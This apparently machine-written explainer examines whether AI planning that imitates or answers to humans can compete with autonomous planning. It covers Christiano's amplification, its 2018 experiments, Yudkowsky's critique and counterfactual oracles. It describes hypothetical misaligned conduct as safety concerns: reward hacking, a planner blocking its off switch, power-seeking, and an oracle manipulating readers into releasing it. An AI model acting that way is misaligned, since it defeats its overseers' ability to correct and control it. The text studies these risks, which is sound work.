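# Whether AI planning that learns from or answers to humans can compete with fully autonomous planning

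## The question and what it assumes about planning

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning means choosing a course of action by working out in advance where it would lead. Route finders, chess programs and the software agents that now write code for hours at a stretch all do it. An AI system can plan by learning to predict what a person would do in its place, by searching for plans that people then accept or reject, or by working and acting alone towards a measured result, with nobody judging the steps in between. Many people who work on AI safety prefer to keep a person in the process, since the person's judgement then limits what the system does. But the person may also limit how well the system does it, because people are slow, expensive and not very good at some kinds of planning. The dispute is over how much human involvement reduces performance, and whether planning that learns from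 humans or answers to them can compete with planning that does neither.

### What a planner does

A planner needs some model of how the world responds to its actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots and self-driving cars, defines a "world model" as a model that predicts how the parts of the surroundings that matter for the task may change, given what has happened so far and a possible sequence of actions. The prediction can be a video of the next few seconds, but it can also be a few numbers or just an estimate of future reward.

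The planner generates candidate plans, uses a model to predict the result of each, and executes the plan with the best predicted result. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the example of moving a cup. The model predicts where each of several sequences of movements would leave the cup, and the planner chooses the sequence predicted to leave it nearest to the desired position. In the paper's experiments, the planner chooses the sequence with the smallest squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal.

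*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) states the same idea formally. The planner has the dynamics P, which give the next state of the world for each state and action, and a reward function R, which scores each state and action. Starting from state s₀, it looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that make the sum R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) as large as possible. Because P and R are separate, the same model can be used with different reward functions. But improving P doesn't correct mistakes in R, and it makes the planner more effective at getting whatever R rewards.

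Many planners never carry out a whole plan. The controller in *ADAPT* (2026), which runs heating and ventilation, plans six steps ahead. It draws 16 candidate sequences in each of three rounds, executes only the first action of the best one, and plans again at the next step from the building's current state. The repeated rounds are meant to produce better candidates. One common method, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), samples some sequences, keeps those with a high predicted return, and samples again from a distribution fitted to them. A person who wanted to approve every candidate from the heating controller would have to read 48 for each adjustment, and most of the steps in them would never be carried out.

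The same stages appear in agents built from language models. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent that uses software tools first tries a sequence of tool calls against a world model, which simulates a response to each call. The response can be just a summary of what would probably happen.

### Rewards, imitation and wrong goals

A programmer can write these stages out, as in the heating controller. Training can also produce a neural network that goes straight from situation to action, with no visible planning. What the network learns depends on how its designers train it.

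In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Nobody has to show it the right answer, so it can find plans that no person has thought of. But it needs many tries, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, pointed out that these could get expensive when the environment is hard to simulate or is the real world. In imitation learning, the system receives records of what people did in various situations and adjusts until it predicts them well. Hubinger thought a system might become an agent by imitating a human, who already is one. But this training gives the system no credit for doing better than the people it imitates.

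The difference can go unnoticed until something changes. In his essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One searches through the continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table of stored moves. They play identically, but if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly and the table loses to nearly anyone. The comparison is a little unfair to systems that imitate people, which generalise far better than a table does, but it shows that searching towards a goal lets a program adapt when the rules change.

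People worry about search partly because a person has to write down the score that the system searches for, and people leave things out. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. If a delivery firm rewarded its software for every parcel marked as delivered, the easiest way to score well might be to mark them all as delivered while they were still at the depot.

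A capable planner with a slightly wrong goal could do worse than that. Money, computing power and access help with almost any long-term goal, so plans that collect them first tend to score well. Plans in which someone interrupts the planner tend to score badly. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off. If the world model includes the off switch and the candidate actions include blocking it, the evaluation stage can rank blocking the switch above leaving it alone, even if the planner has no malice or fear.

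Shah calls this the Misspecified Goal argument, and he has doubts about how people use it. He argues that people tend to explain any clever system that nobody understands by saying it is pursuing a goal, then extend that explanation to extreme cases where they should be much less sure. An intelligent system that gathers no power is possible in principle. In the discussion under the essay, he accepts the argument for an AI that does have goals, but whether general intelligence brings such goals with it remains open and contested.

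### Three kinds of planner

A human-emulating planner gets its ability from predicting what a person or group would do or answer. A supervised planner can get its plans from anywhere, but a plan counts as good only if a human overseer, who may have AI help, judges it good. An autonomous planner finds plans through its own search or learning. Its designers train or score it on outcomes, and it acts without anyone judging its steps.

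An AI system can emulate a human without being supervised by one, and the reverse is also possible. Discussions of AI safety often conflate the two because both centre on a human. Suppose a program searches millions of delivery routes by brute force and submits the best one to a dispatcher for approval. It is supervised, but it doesn't find routes the way a human would. A second program that has learned to predict the dispatcher's decisions, and sends out the vans while she sleeps, emulates her without supervision.

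Emulation and supervision also protect against bad plans in different ways. Emulation relies on the hope that the system will propose roughly what a decent person would have proposed, while supervision relies on the overseer's ability to spot a bad plan and refuse it. So an objection to one may not apply to the other. If predicting a person accurately turns out to take enormous computing power, that is a problem for emulation, but the dispatcher can keep using her brute-force route finder.

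A planner can learn from footage of people without being human-emulating. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts what a person in a kitchen will do next more accurately than earlier specialised models did. The researchers then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot video and used it to make robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects. They gave the system a picture of the desired result, and it searched for movements that would produce that result, without predicting what a person would have done. The videos of people helped train the system's model of the world, which it used to plan autonomously towards a goal that a human supplied.

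Agents based on language models usually combine two kinds of training, first predicting text that people wrote and then reinforcement learning on human ratings or measured results.

### What supervising a plan can mean

"A person checks the plan" sounds like one job. An invented example shows that it is several.

A van has to visit 20 stops, including the depot where it starts and ends. There are 19 choices for the first stop after the depot, then 18, and so on, which makes 19! possible orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different tours, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to measure them all.

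Measuring one tour is easier. The dispatcher looks up 20 distances and adds them up, and within a few minutes she knows how far the van will drive. She can also check that no stop is missing and whether the driver will be back before the depot closes, and in that sense she can check that the plan works.

She has not checked that it is the best. Her sum contains no information about the other tours, any of which might be shorter. She can get part of the way with a trick: every tour has to enter and leave each stop, so no tour can be shorter than half the total of the two shortest roads at every stop. If the proposed tour is only 5 per cent above that figure, she can stop worrying. Often the figure is too low to settle anything. Software can settle it, since exact methods that reuse partial results deal with 20 stops in a few hundred million steps, which takes a computer seconds. But then she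 is trusting the program, because she could not follow those steps herself. (Complexity theory gives a formal account of this gap between finding an answer and checking one.)

Adding up distances can't show whether a plan has bad side effects. The shortest tour may take a heavy van past a school as the children come out, or leave the driver no time to eat, and neither problem appears in the table of distances. The dispatcher will notice such problems only if she knows the streets or thinks to ask, and she has no list of everything that could go wrong.

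Finally, the table itself may be wrong. A tour can pass every check against it and still cross a bridge that closed last week. *Physical AI* states that a planner which ranks candidate actions needs an accurate model of what those actions lead to. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) reports that the plan with the best predicted result can do worse than another when both are carried out. The researchers tested this by restoring the same starting state before executing each candidate. A delivery firm cannot rerun the same morning to compare tours this way.

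An autonomous planner has an advantage here if its reward depends on when the van actually gets back. A closed bridge then lowers the score, and the planner can learn from it without anyone inspecting the table. But it learns only after a van is late, which may be acceptable for parcels, while a similar mistake at a power station would not be. The reward also doesn't account for the school unless somebody included it in the score. A human overseer might do better on that point, which is probably the best reason for having one.

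The claim that people can supervise a plan is easy to believe if supervising means checking a route's total, but much harder to believe if it means vouching for the whole plan and the model behind it.

### What "competitive" means

A safer planner is competitive if it comes close enough to the best autonomous planner in quality, speed and cost that users give up little by choosing it. What they give up is called its capability cost. The delivery firm, for example, might get a tour that is 3 per cent longer, wait twenty minutes for the dispatcher to approve it, and pay her wages. How much these losses matter depends on the business. A firm that plans its rounds the evening before will hardly notice the twenty minutes, but one that re-plans every few minutes around traffic jams cannot wait that long.

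Hubinger divides competitiveness differently, into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use that safer method to build the system without losing its lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A method can have one property without the other. For example, a supervised planner might cost little to train but need so much of its overseers' time that nobody could use it for anything urgent.

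Capability cost is also called the "alignment tax". On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, contributors markovial and Dakara explain it by describing its two extremes. With no tax, making a system safe doesn't reduce its performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes. They also credit the researcher Paul Christiano with identifying two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

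Competitiveness matters to safety because people will give up only so much for a safer method. A firm that accepts worse plans for the sake of safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. Regulation can relieve that pressure, but the greater a safe method's disadvantage, the harder it is to get everyone to keep using it. Hubinger rejects the proposal to "do nothing" on related grounds. Doing nothing is perfectly safe in itself, but it leaves the world as exposed to everyone else's systems as before.

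Supervision also comes in degrees. The dispatcher can approve every turn, every route, or only the month's results. The less often she checks, the faster the system runs and the less she knows about what it does. The argument over human-supervised planning is largely about how closely people should supervise. That depends on whether planning splits into an easy part that people can supervise and a hard part that they can leave to the machine, and on how much capability they lose by supervising.

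## Copying a human planner, then amplifying one, 2015–2018

The simplest planner that emulates a human is a copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Paul Christiano examined the idea in his essay *Against mimicry*. Suppose a user operates a robot by remote control. A predictor learns from her commands and later issues the commands itself. If she knows things that the robot's sensors miss, the predictor predicts her commands as well as it can from what the sensors record.

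Christiano saw a large safety advantage in copying the user. A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so if the user would never plot to take over the world, her copy won't either. Copying also doesn't require anyone to write down a score. If the user is bad at the task, he thought, other AI systems could help her while she demonstrates it. He also thought the predictor could use ordinary planning software as a tool, which answers the objection that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve that person's problem. For example, running a route finder might help it predict which route a dispatcher will pick.

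His serious objection was that people and machines can do different things, so in any complex domain a machine's copy of a human planner will be inexact, and even the closest copy it can make may be useless.

### The block-stacking robot

Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95 per cent of her trials, taking about 3 seconds each time. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, and it can easily fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures.

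| What happens in a trial | Human | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks stacked in 3 seconds | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocks stacked in 10 seconds | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pile collapses | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the robot fails with probability q and otherwise stacks slowly. If the human and the robot each make one attempt, they do the same thing only when both fail, which has probability 0.05 × q. This is largest when q = 1, so a robot that always fails matches the human most often, 5 per cent of the time, while one that always succeeds never matches her.

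KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the same ranking. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the robot's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the robot's probability to the human's. The robot that always fails gets log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. A robot that ever stacks slowly gets an infinite divergence, because one term divides by the human's probability of a slow stack, which is zero.

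Christiano also mentions how hard it is to tell the robot from the human, but the result depends on how this is measured. A judge who knows the habits of both and sees one trial will guess correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. If the measure also accounts for the judge's confidence, the robot that always fails again scores best.

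The user wants a slow, successful stack, which the human never produces. So an imitator isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and the user wouldn't want that guarantee. Christiano thought the obvious response was to return to maximising something, either the result or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. He called that sensible, but it brings back the problems of searching for a high score. He thought it was worth trying to repair imitation first.

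### Meeting the machine halfway

The person can adapt to the machine instead. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game with a human called Hugh, an AI system called Arthur that learns to copy him, and another called Eva that guesses which of them produced a piece of work. Training rewards Arthur whenever Eva mistakes his work for Hugh's. Hugh tries to make his work look like Arthur's, but he must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down so that Arthur could copy him. Arthur could no longer fool Eva by always failing, because Hugh never fails.

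The game adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. In Christiano's version, the source of the genuine examples cooperates with the network that produces the fakes.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learning system can't do. Eva learns the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. A system trained to satisfy that rule may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano proposes that the player look at Eva's rule and stop collecting stars. Eva then learns another rule, the player adjusts again, and so on.

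However, Arthur can learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, meaning the tasks that both can complete in ways Eva can't tell apart. A system limited to this intersection can be much weaker than either of them. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, for example, it can't move at all. Hugh also has to understand how Eva distinguishes him from Arthur, so Eva's model must be readable or her feedback very detailed. The game takes a lot of human labour, although Christiano hoped that a finished system would need a person for only a few of its decisions.

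Christiano pointed out that, in planning, a judge may easily tell a winning sequence of moves from a losing one but be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. A system that copies single steps can therefore look human at every step and still play badly. He suggested that the demonstrator could explain each step, which would make the training data richer but also more expensive.

To get past the intersection, Christiano wanted the AI to imitate a human who already has AI help. One system might handle a robot's basic movements while a person directs the robot through a complicated job. A second system learns from the record of that job how to combine the movements, and it can then help with the next demonstration. An expert with good enough assistants could far outperform an unaided human, and so could a system that copied her. Christiano suspected that this approach could make full use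 of existing AI abilities, though he called it a big open question.

He conceded that learning to imitate someone is often harder than reaching the goal by other means. He also saw that his scheme might amount to standard reinforcement learning with an unnecessary and expensive person added in a domain with a clear result, such as a board game. The scheme would be competitive there only if the person contributed enough to justify the cost of her time.

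### Whether predicting a planner takes a planner

The copycat is appealing partly because it seems to need only prediction. Researchers argued about this in a 2016 exchange on act-based systems, which choose each action by what the user would want them to do, and goal-directed systems, which work towards a long-term aim.

Jessica Taylor presented an argument she credited to Nate Soares. A predictor can't simulate a person's brain atom by atom because that would take too much computing power. It may instead infer the person's goal and use its own planning ability to find the plan they will make. In that case, its builders need to understand planning before they can trust its predictions. Taylor wasn't fully convinced and said she was presenting the argument as strongly as she could.

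Another participant saw no need for any of this, because people build predictors for many systems without understanding every part of them. A machine can learn to predict the weather without a hand-built component for weather, the participant argued, so it might also learn an approximate model of how people think and use it to predict what planners will do.

Taylor replied that people constantly decide what to think about next. Someone facing a complicated mathematical question breaks it into parts, and a predictor of her answer may have to do the same. If it picks unhelpful parts, it will waste its computing power. Shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict the result of a minute of human thought, but probably not the result of two weeks. A predictor that can choose what to think about well enough to anticipate her answer plans at least as competently as she does, perhaps in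 a way nobody can follow.

Christiano agreed with most of this. He wrote that a safety scheme that "just" needs a predictor doesn't necessarily make the problem easier, because predicting an intelligent agent is one of the hard cases and gives builders as many chances of disaster as building general AI. But he disagreed that researchers first had to find the correct theory of decision-making, since a system that defers to people could start with a mistaken theory and let them correct it.

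By the end, the participants accepted that a network might learn to plan without anyone understanding how. Taylor still worried about accuracy. A very accurate predictor of a decent person would be safe, but a fairly accurate one might not be, because it could be excellent at planning and mediocre at working out what the person is planning for. Its predictions might look right throughout training, and then it might produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal. The accuracy of the prediction would therefore limit how much protection emulation gives, and the builders would still have had to create a capable planner.

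### Splitting a question and learning from the answers

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, a way to train an AI repeatedly on the answers of a person who has AI help. A person, H, receives a hard question and thinks of smaller questions that would help her answer it. An AI assistant, X, answers the smaller questions, and H uses those answers to write her own answer to the original question. In a step called distillation, a new version of X trains on pairs of original questions and final answers, so that it learns to answer directly the questions that previously took H and X together. H then works with the improved assistant, and the cycle repeats.

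At the start X answers at random and is no help, but the person can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, she can then answer questions that split into easy ones. X learns these answers too, and the range of questions they can handle grows. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself if together they do 10 per cent better than one.

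In January 2016 Christiano described the idealised limit of this process, which he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on without end. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement.

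House hunting shows why such a tree might be able to plan. There may be hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in dozens of ways that matter. One person with years to spare could investigate them all. In the tree, the person at the top gives each city to a copy, who gives each neighbourhood to another copy, so nobody has a big job. But some critics saw no reason to expect such a tree to do what a person does by thinking for a long time. Someone who visits forty neighbourhoods may realise halfway through that she has been asking the wrong questions, which a copy who sees only one neighbourhood is unlikely to notice.

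No one can build the infinite tree, so a real system would have to approximate it. It could use a predictor to guess what a person with assistants would answer, or a learner to search for answers that such a person would rate highly. Neither approach can be more capable than the predictor or learner it uses. Christiano guessed that the approach that searches for high ratings could be as capable as its learner, but that pure human emulation, which predicts people's answers, probably couldn't be as capable as its predictor.

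### The likeness to AlphaGo Zero

People often explained amplification by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead to find better ones. The network then learns to suggest those better moves, which gives the next search a better starting point. In amplification, the person and her assistants take the place of the search.

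But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program always has an outside check on whether its search is improving. Amplification has no such check, because the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the results. If she combines them badly, nothing in the training will correct her.

The likeness also leaves out much of Christiano's plan for safety. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu warns against treating the plan as only repeated imitation. The amplified team would also inspect the new assistant's reasoning and score its actions, an idea from work on approval-directed agents. Zhu says that in each cycle the newly trained assistant is stronger than the old one but weaker than the team that trained it, so the team should still be able to catch it if it tries something underhand.

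In March 2017 Christiano estimated the extra cost of training with an amplified overseer as the slowdown from learning what to reward, plus the share of training steps that call on the overseer multiplied by the overseer's cost relative to the AI agent. He said he would be happy with an extra cost of 20%, made up of a 10% slowdown and an overseer that costs 1,000 times as much as the agent but is used in only 0.01% of steps (10% + 0.01% × 1,000). The total depends heavily on how often the overseer is needed. If training called on the same overseer in 1% of steps, the extra cost would be 10% + 1% × 1,000 = 1,010%, and training would cost about eleven times as much as the unsafe method.

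Slow overseers are also tolerable if the AI rarely consults them. In *Act based agents*, Christiano accepts that people might take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds, as long as they can get help from other AI systems.

He thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50 per cent, that his basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art systems by model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns what to do without an explicit model of the world. His estimate did not cover systems that plan extensively with such a model, which he identified as a likely obstacle.

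### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether the training loop works at all. They used five puzzles with known answers and replaced the human with a short hand-written program that split each question into subquestions. The number of calls to this program is a proxy for how often a real system would have to consult a person.

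| Task | What the learner had to answer | How the program split the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the repeats, then the same number again, plus one if the total is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition, find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
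| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another, in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, get the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

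The learner, a Transformer neural network, received all the facts of each puzzle, such as the full list of links in a shortest-path puzzle. The splitting program never received the whole list. It could query simple facts, such as whether a link runs from one point to another, and it got correct replies. It passed all harder questions to the learner. The learner trained on the answers this process produced, without access to the true answers.

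To call the splitting program less often, Christiano and his co-authors trained another network to imitate it and used that network to produce the learner's training data. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards 64, getting harder each time the learner could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data.

For comparison, the researchers trained networks directly on true answers. Christiano and colleagues report that amplification solved the tasks "with at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps. It needed about twice as much computation per question because the system had to work out its own training answers. But direct training needed tens of millions of true answers, while amplification needed no more than 24,000 calls to the splitting program on any task. A person in that program's place could have made a few thousand decisions, but could not have supplied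 tens of millions of examples.

Accuracy fell slightly with depth. The learner was always a little less accurate than the team it was copying. The team was slightly less accurate at each level than the learner was one level shallower, because the team had to get several smaller answers right at once.

#### Shortest path, step by step

Finding the shortest path is the task that most resembles planning. With one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, D→F and C→F, the shortest path from A to F goes through C and takes two steps, while the path through B takes three.

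Early in training the learner has learned nothing, but the program can check whether two points are directly linked. When asked how far F is from C, the program finds the link and returns 1. The learner copies such answers until it has learned all the one-step distances.

The program next chooses the first point on the way from A to F. It gets one candidate, say B, from the learner. The other, say C, is either a second suggestion from the learner or a random neighbour of A. The program checks that A links to both, then uses the learner to estimate how far each is from F. (The paper's listing uses the distance from "z", which is itself one of the candidates, but only the distance to the destination makes sense.) The learner has already learned that C is one step from F, so the program chooses C if the learner's guess for B is above 1.

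To find the distance from A to F, the program picks C as the first point after A, confirms that A links to C, gets the distance from C to F from the learner, and adds 1. The learner then trains on the result, 2. Once it reliably gives distances of two steps, the program can use those answers to find distances of three.

The procedure relies on a standard equation, in which d(x, y) is the shortest distance from x to y:

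d(x, y) = 1 + the smallest d(z, y) among all points z directly linked from x

The program compares only two candidates at a time. It finds the smallest value gradually, as better suggestions replace worse ones over many rounds of training. Christiano and his co-authors compare this kind of process to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

Here planning splits into an easy part and a hard part. The program checks single links and compares two numbers, while the network keeps track of the map and estimates distances. But the split works because the programmers already knew that every remaining stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. A textbook search algorithm uses the same fact to solve the puzzle exactly, looking at each of the 128 links at most once. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can improve on the answers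 it gets by splitting up a problem, without those answers becoming nonsense. It doesn't show whether the result can compete with a good autonomous planner, because the researchers compared it only with another way of training the same kind of network.

#### From puzzles to real plans

Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a machine could learn to split messy ones. They also had a ready-made supply of questions that covered every smaller question the program would ask, but for a real task somebody would have to design that supply.

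The real task they had in mind was choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI could imitate human judgements of such designs, but these may be far from the best. It could instead learn from results, but each would take ten years to arrive. With amplification, a person would ask assistants to compare the usefulness, costs and risks of each design, and the assistants would split these questions further, down to matters such as typical delays or the price of similar projects. Somebody would still have to decide how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a cheaper ticket, and the authors hoped the system would learn such value judgements along with the facts. They cited human organisations, which often outperform individuals, as evidence that dividing up a task this way can work.

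They expected that modelling a person's decisions on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, which researchers now have. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a human developer who split the work of answering science questions into steps for language models to follow, then found the steps that failed and split them further. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts more effectively, which is useful but easier than splitting up a difficult plan.

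### Yudkowsky's challenges

In March 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described his doubts about amplification, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the idea. His overall complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but only in ways that seemed to make another difficulty worse.

Yudkowsky first questioned the claim that a team of safe assistants is itself safe. Thousands of kind people could each follow a few rules for passing slips of paper and together run a computation that none of them understands. Their kindness wouldn't affect the computation, because none of them could tell whether it was doing good or harm. He feared that amplification would produce such a bureaucracy. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that safe parts always make a safe whole. He argued that systems become dangerous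 through particular kinds of optimisation, so he wanted to start with weak agents that did none of the dangerous kind and combine them in ways that added ability without introducing dangerous optimisation.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the bureaucracy would be clever enough. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and are switched off when the day ends. He thought that, however many there were, they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, only by blindly operating a larger program that contained the understanding they lacked. Christiano thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he proposed running experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. The five puzzles couldn't settle this disagreement, because their designers knew in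 advance how to split them.

Yudkowsky granted that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, and he found this the most interesting part of Christiano's thinking. With most training methods, checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals, is much harder. A perfect copy of an honest programmer would avoid this problem. But copying someone perfectly may take more ability than doing their job better than they do. For example, imitating a dead Go master so exactly that scholars can't tell the difference is harder than playing better than he did.

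In practice, any copy would be imperfect, and its safety would depend on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky would trust a copy that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent, though not one that had merely passed for human in conversation, because it could have any property that a human judge can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He said he was relying instead on overseers who could see the bad side effects of an action, helped by some access to the AI's reasoning, and on ways to make the AI reliable in unusual situations. He said he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

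Zhu's account of Christiano's views gives another reason for tolerating imperfect copies. An assistant doesn't have to share all its user's values if it is cautious, asks when it is unsure and avoids obvious catastrophes. Christiano expected that a somewhat cautious assistant would want to become more so, and that small errors would therefore shrink over successive rounds of training. Zhu admits that this is an intuition and that it is still an open question how to keep a system safe as amplification makes it more capable.

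The two men came closest to agreeing about efficiency. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the scheme in which a million different predictors would check one another, with real people settling the cases where they disagreed. He estimated, without much confidence, that weeding out the dishonest predictors could take 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano guessed that far fewer would do, and he had already lost faith in using so many predictors. Yudkowsky said he could accept a system twenty times slower than its unsafe rivals but not one a million times slower. Christiano set himself a stricter limit because he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

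## Counterfactual oracles and later predictors, 2017–2026

Amplification trains an AI on answers that people write with its help. A more direct way to use human planning is to ask an oracle, a system that only answers questions, to predict what people would conclude if they had the time. People act on an oracle's answers, so it can change the events it predicts, even though it looks like a safe source of plans because it takes no other actions.

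### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose investors trust an oracle's forecasts of a share price. If it forecasts a crash, they sell and the price ends the month at 20. If it forecasts calm, they keep their shares and the price ends at 100. If it publishes nothing, the price ends at 98.

If the oracle is scored by the square of its error, forecasts of 20 and 100 both earn a perfect score because both are self-confirming. The score gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves investors with their savings. In a market where prices don't match forecasts exactly, the crash might even score better. If the price typically ends about 1 away from the forecast after a crash and about 10 away in a calm market, the expected penalty is about 1 for forecasting the crash and 100 for forecasting calm. Rubi and Johannes take this to its extreme in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, arguing that because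 life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a bigger problem in planning, because people deliberately carry out plans. If a delivery firm asks an oracle what its network will look like in a year and then builds whatever the oracle describes, many different answers would turn out to be correct. The oracle would in effect choose the firm's plan, and the firm wouldn't know why that plan was chosen.

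Some useful forecasts also make themselves false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its answer to prevent them. An oracle that warns of a bridge collapse would lose points if engineers repaired the bridge in time.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle, an AI that earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle would be arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one message it could write would lead people to release it, and that it would value release above anything else.

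The oracle receives a question about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and writes an answer o. A random event, called an erasure, then hides the answer with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only afterwards read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

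R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is highest when o equals the mean of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Its average is −(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)², and the oracle can improve only the second term, by answering with the mean.

The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so its expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its average score during erasures. During an erasure the answer can't influence F, so the best answer is the mean of F when nobody reads the answer, which for the share is 98. When investors read "98", they stay calm and the price ends at 100. The forecast misses by 2, but it doesn't cause a crash. The oracle also gets no reward for persuading its readers to release it, because the operators shut it down before they read the message.

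*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram of causes and effects. No arrow runs from the actual world, where people read the answer, to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

This safeguard makes answers less accurate, at least when they affect what they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the network published it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the prediction. So if the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true for this company. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions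 but not on published ones, since companies then earned 30 per cent more than it had learned to predict. The experiment shows that a network trained with this reward formula learns to predict the undisturbed profit, but this network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment can't show that the design restrains a manipulative oracle.

The oracle is also limited to questions that the automatic system can score. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

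### Asking what a team would conclude

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restated the design in machine-learning terms. In supervised learning, a system adjusts its answers towards correct examples, called labels, and in Dai's version it never stops learning. People or instruments must produce each label without influence from the oracle's answer, although they may see the question. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides which questions become training examples, so the oracle can't tell which answers will be used for training.

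Dai connected this with Christiano's idea of counterfactual oversight, in which a system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do if it had consulted her. Used this way, the oracle plans by emulating humans. For example, the manager of a delivery firm could ask the oracle what plan a team of five experts would recommend after a month's work. The oracle writes its prediction of their report, and a computer seals it. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the manager opens the report and gets a month's planning in a few minutes. Otherwise, the report stays sealed while a real team does the month's work. A program then compares the two reports, and the oracle learns from the difference.

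Because the draw comes last, the hidden questions are a fair sample of all questions. Christiano argued that a learner which behaves well on its training examples must therefore behave well in use too. This is a strong argument about average behaviour but a weaker one about rare disasters. If the oracle gives one disastrous answer in its lifetime, there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody reads it before training can correct the oracle.

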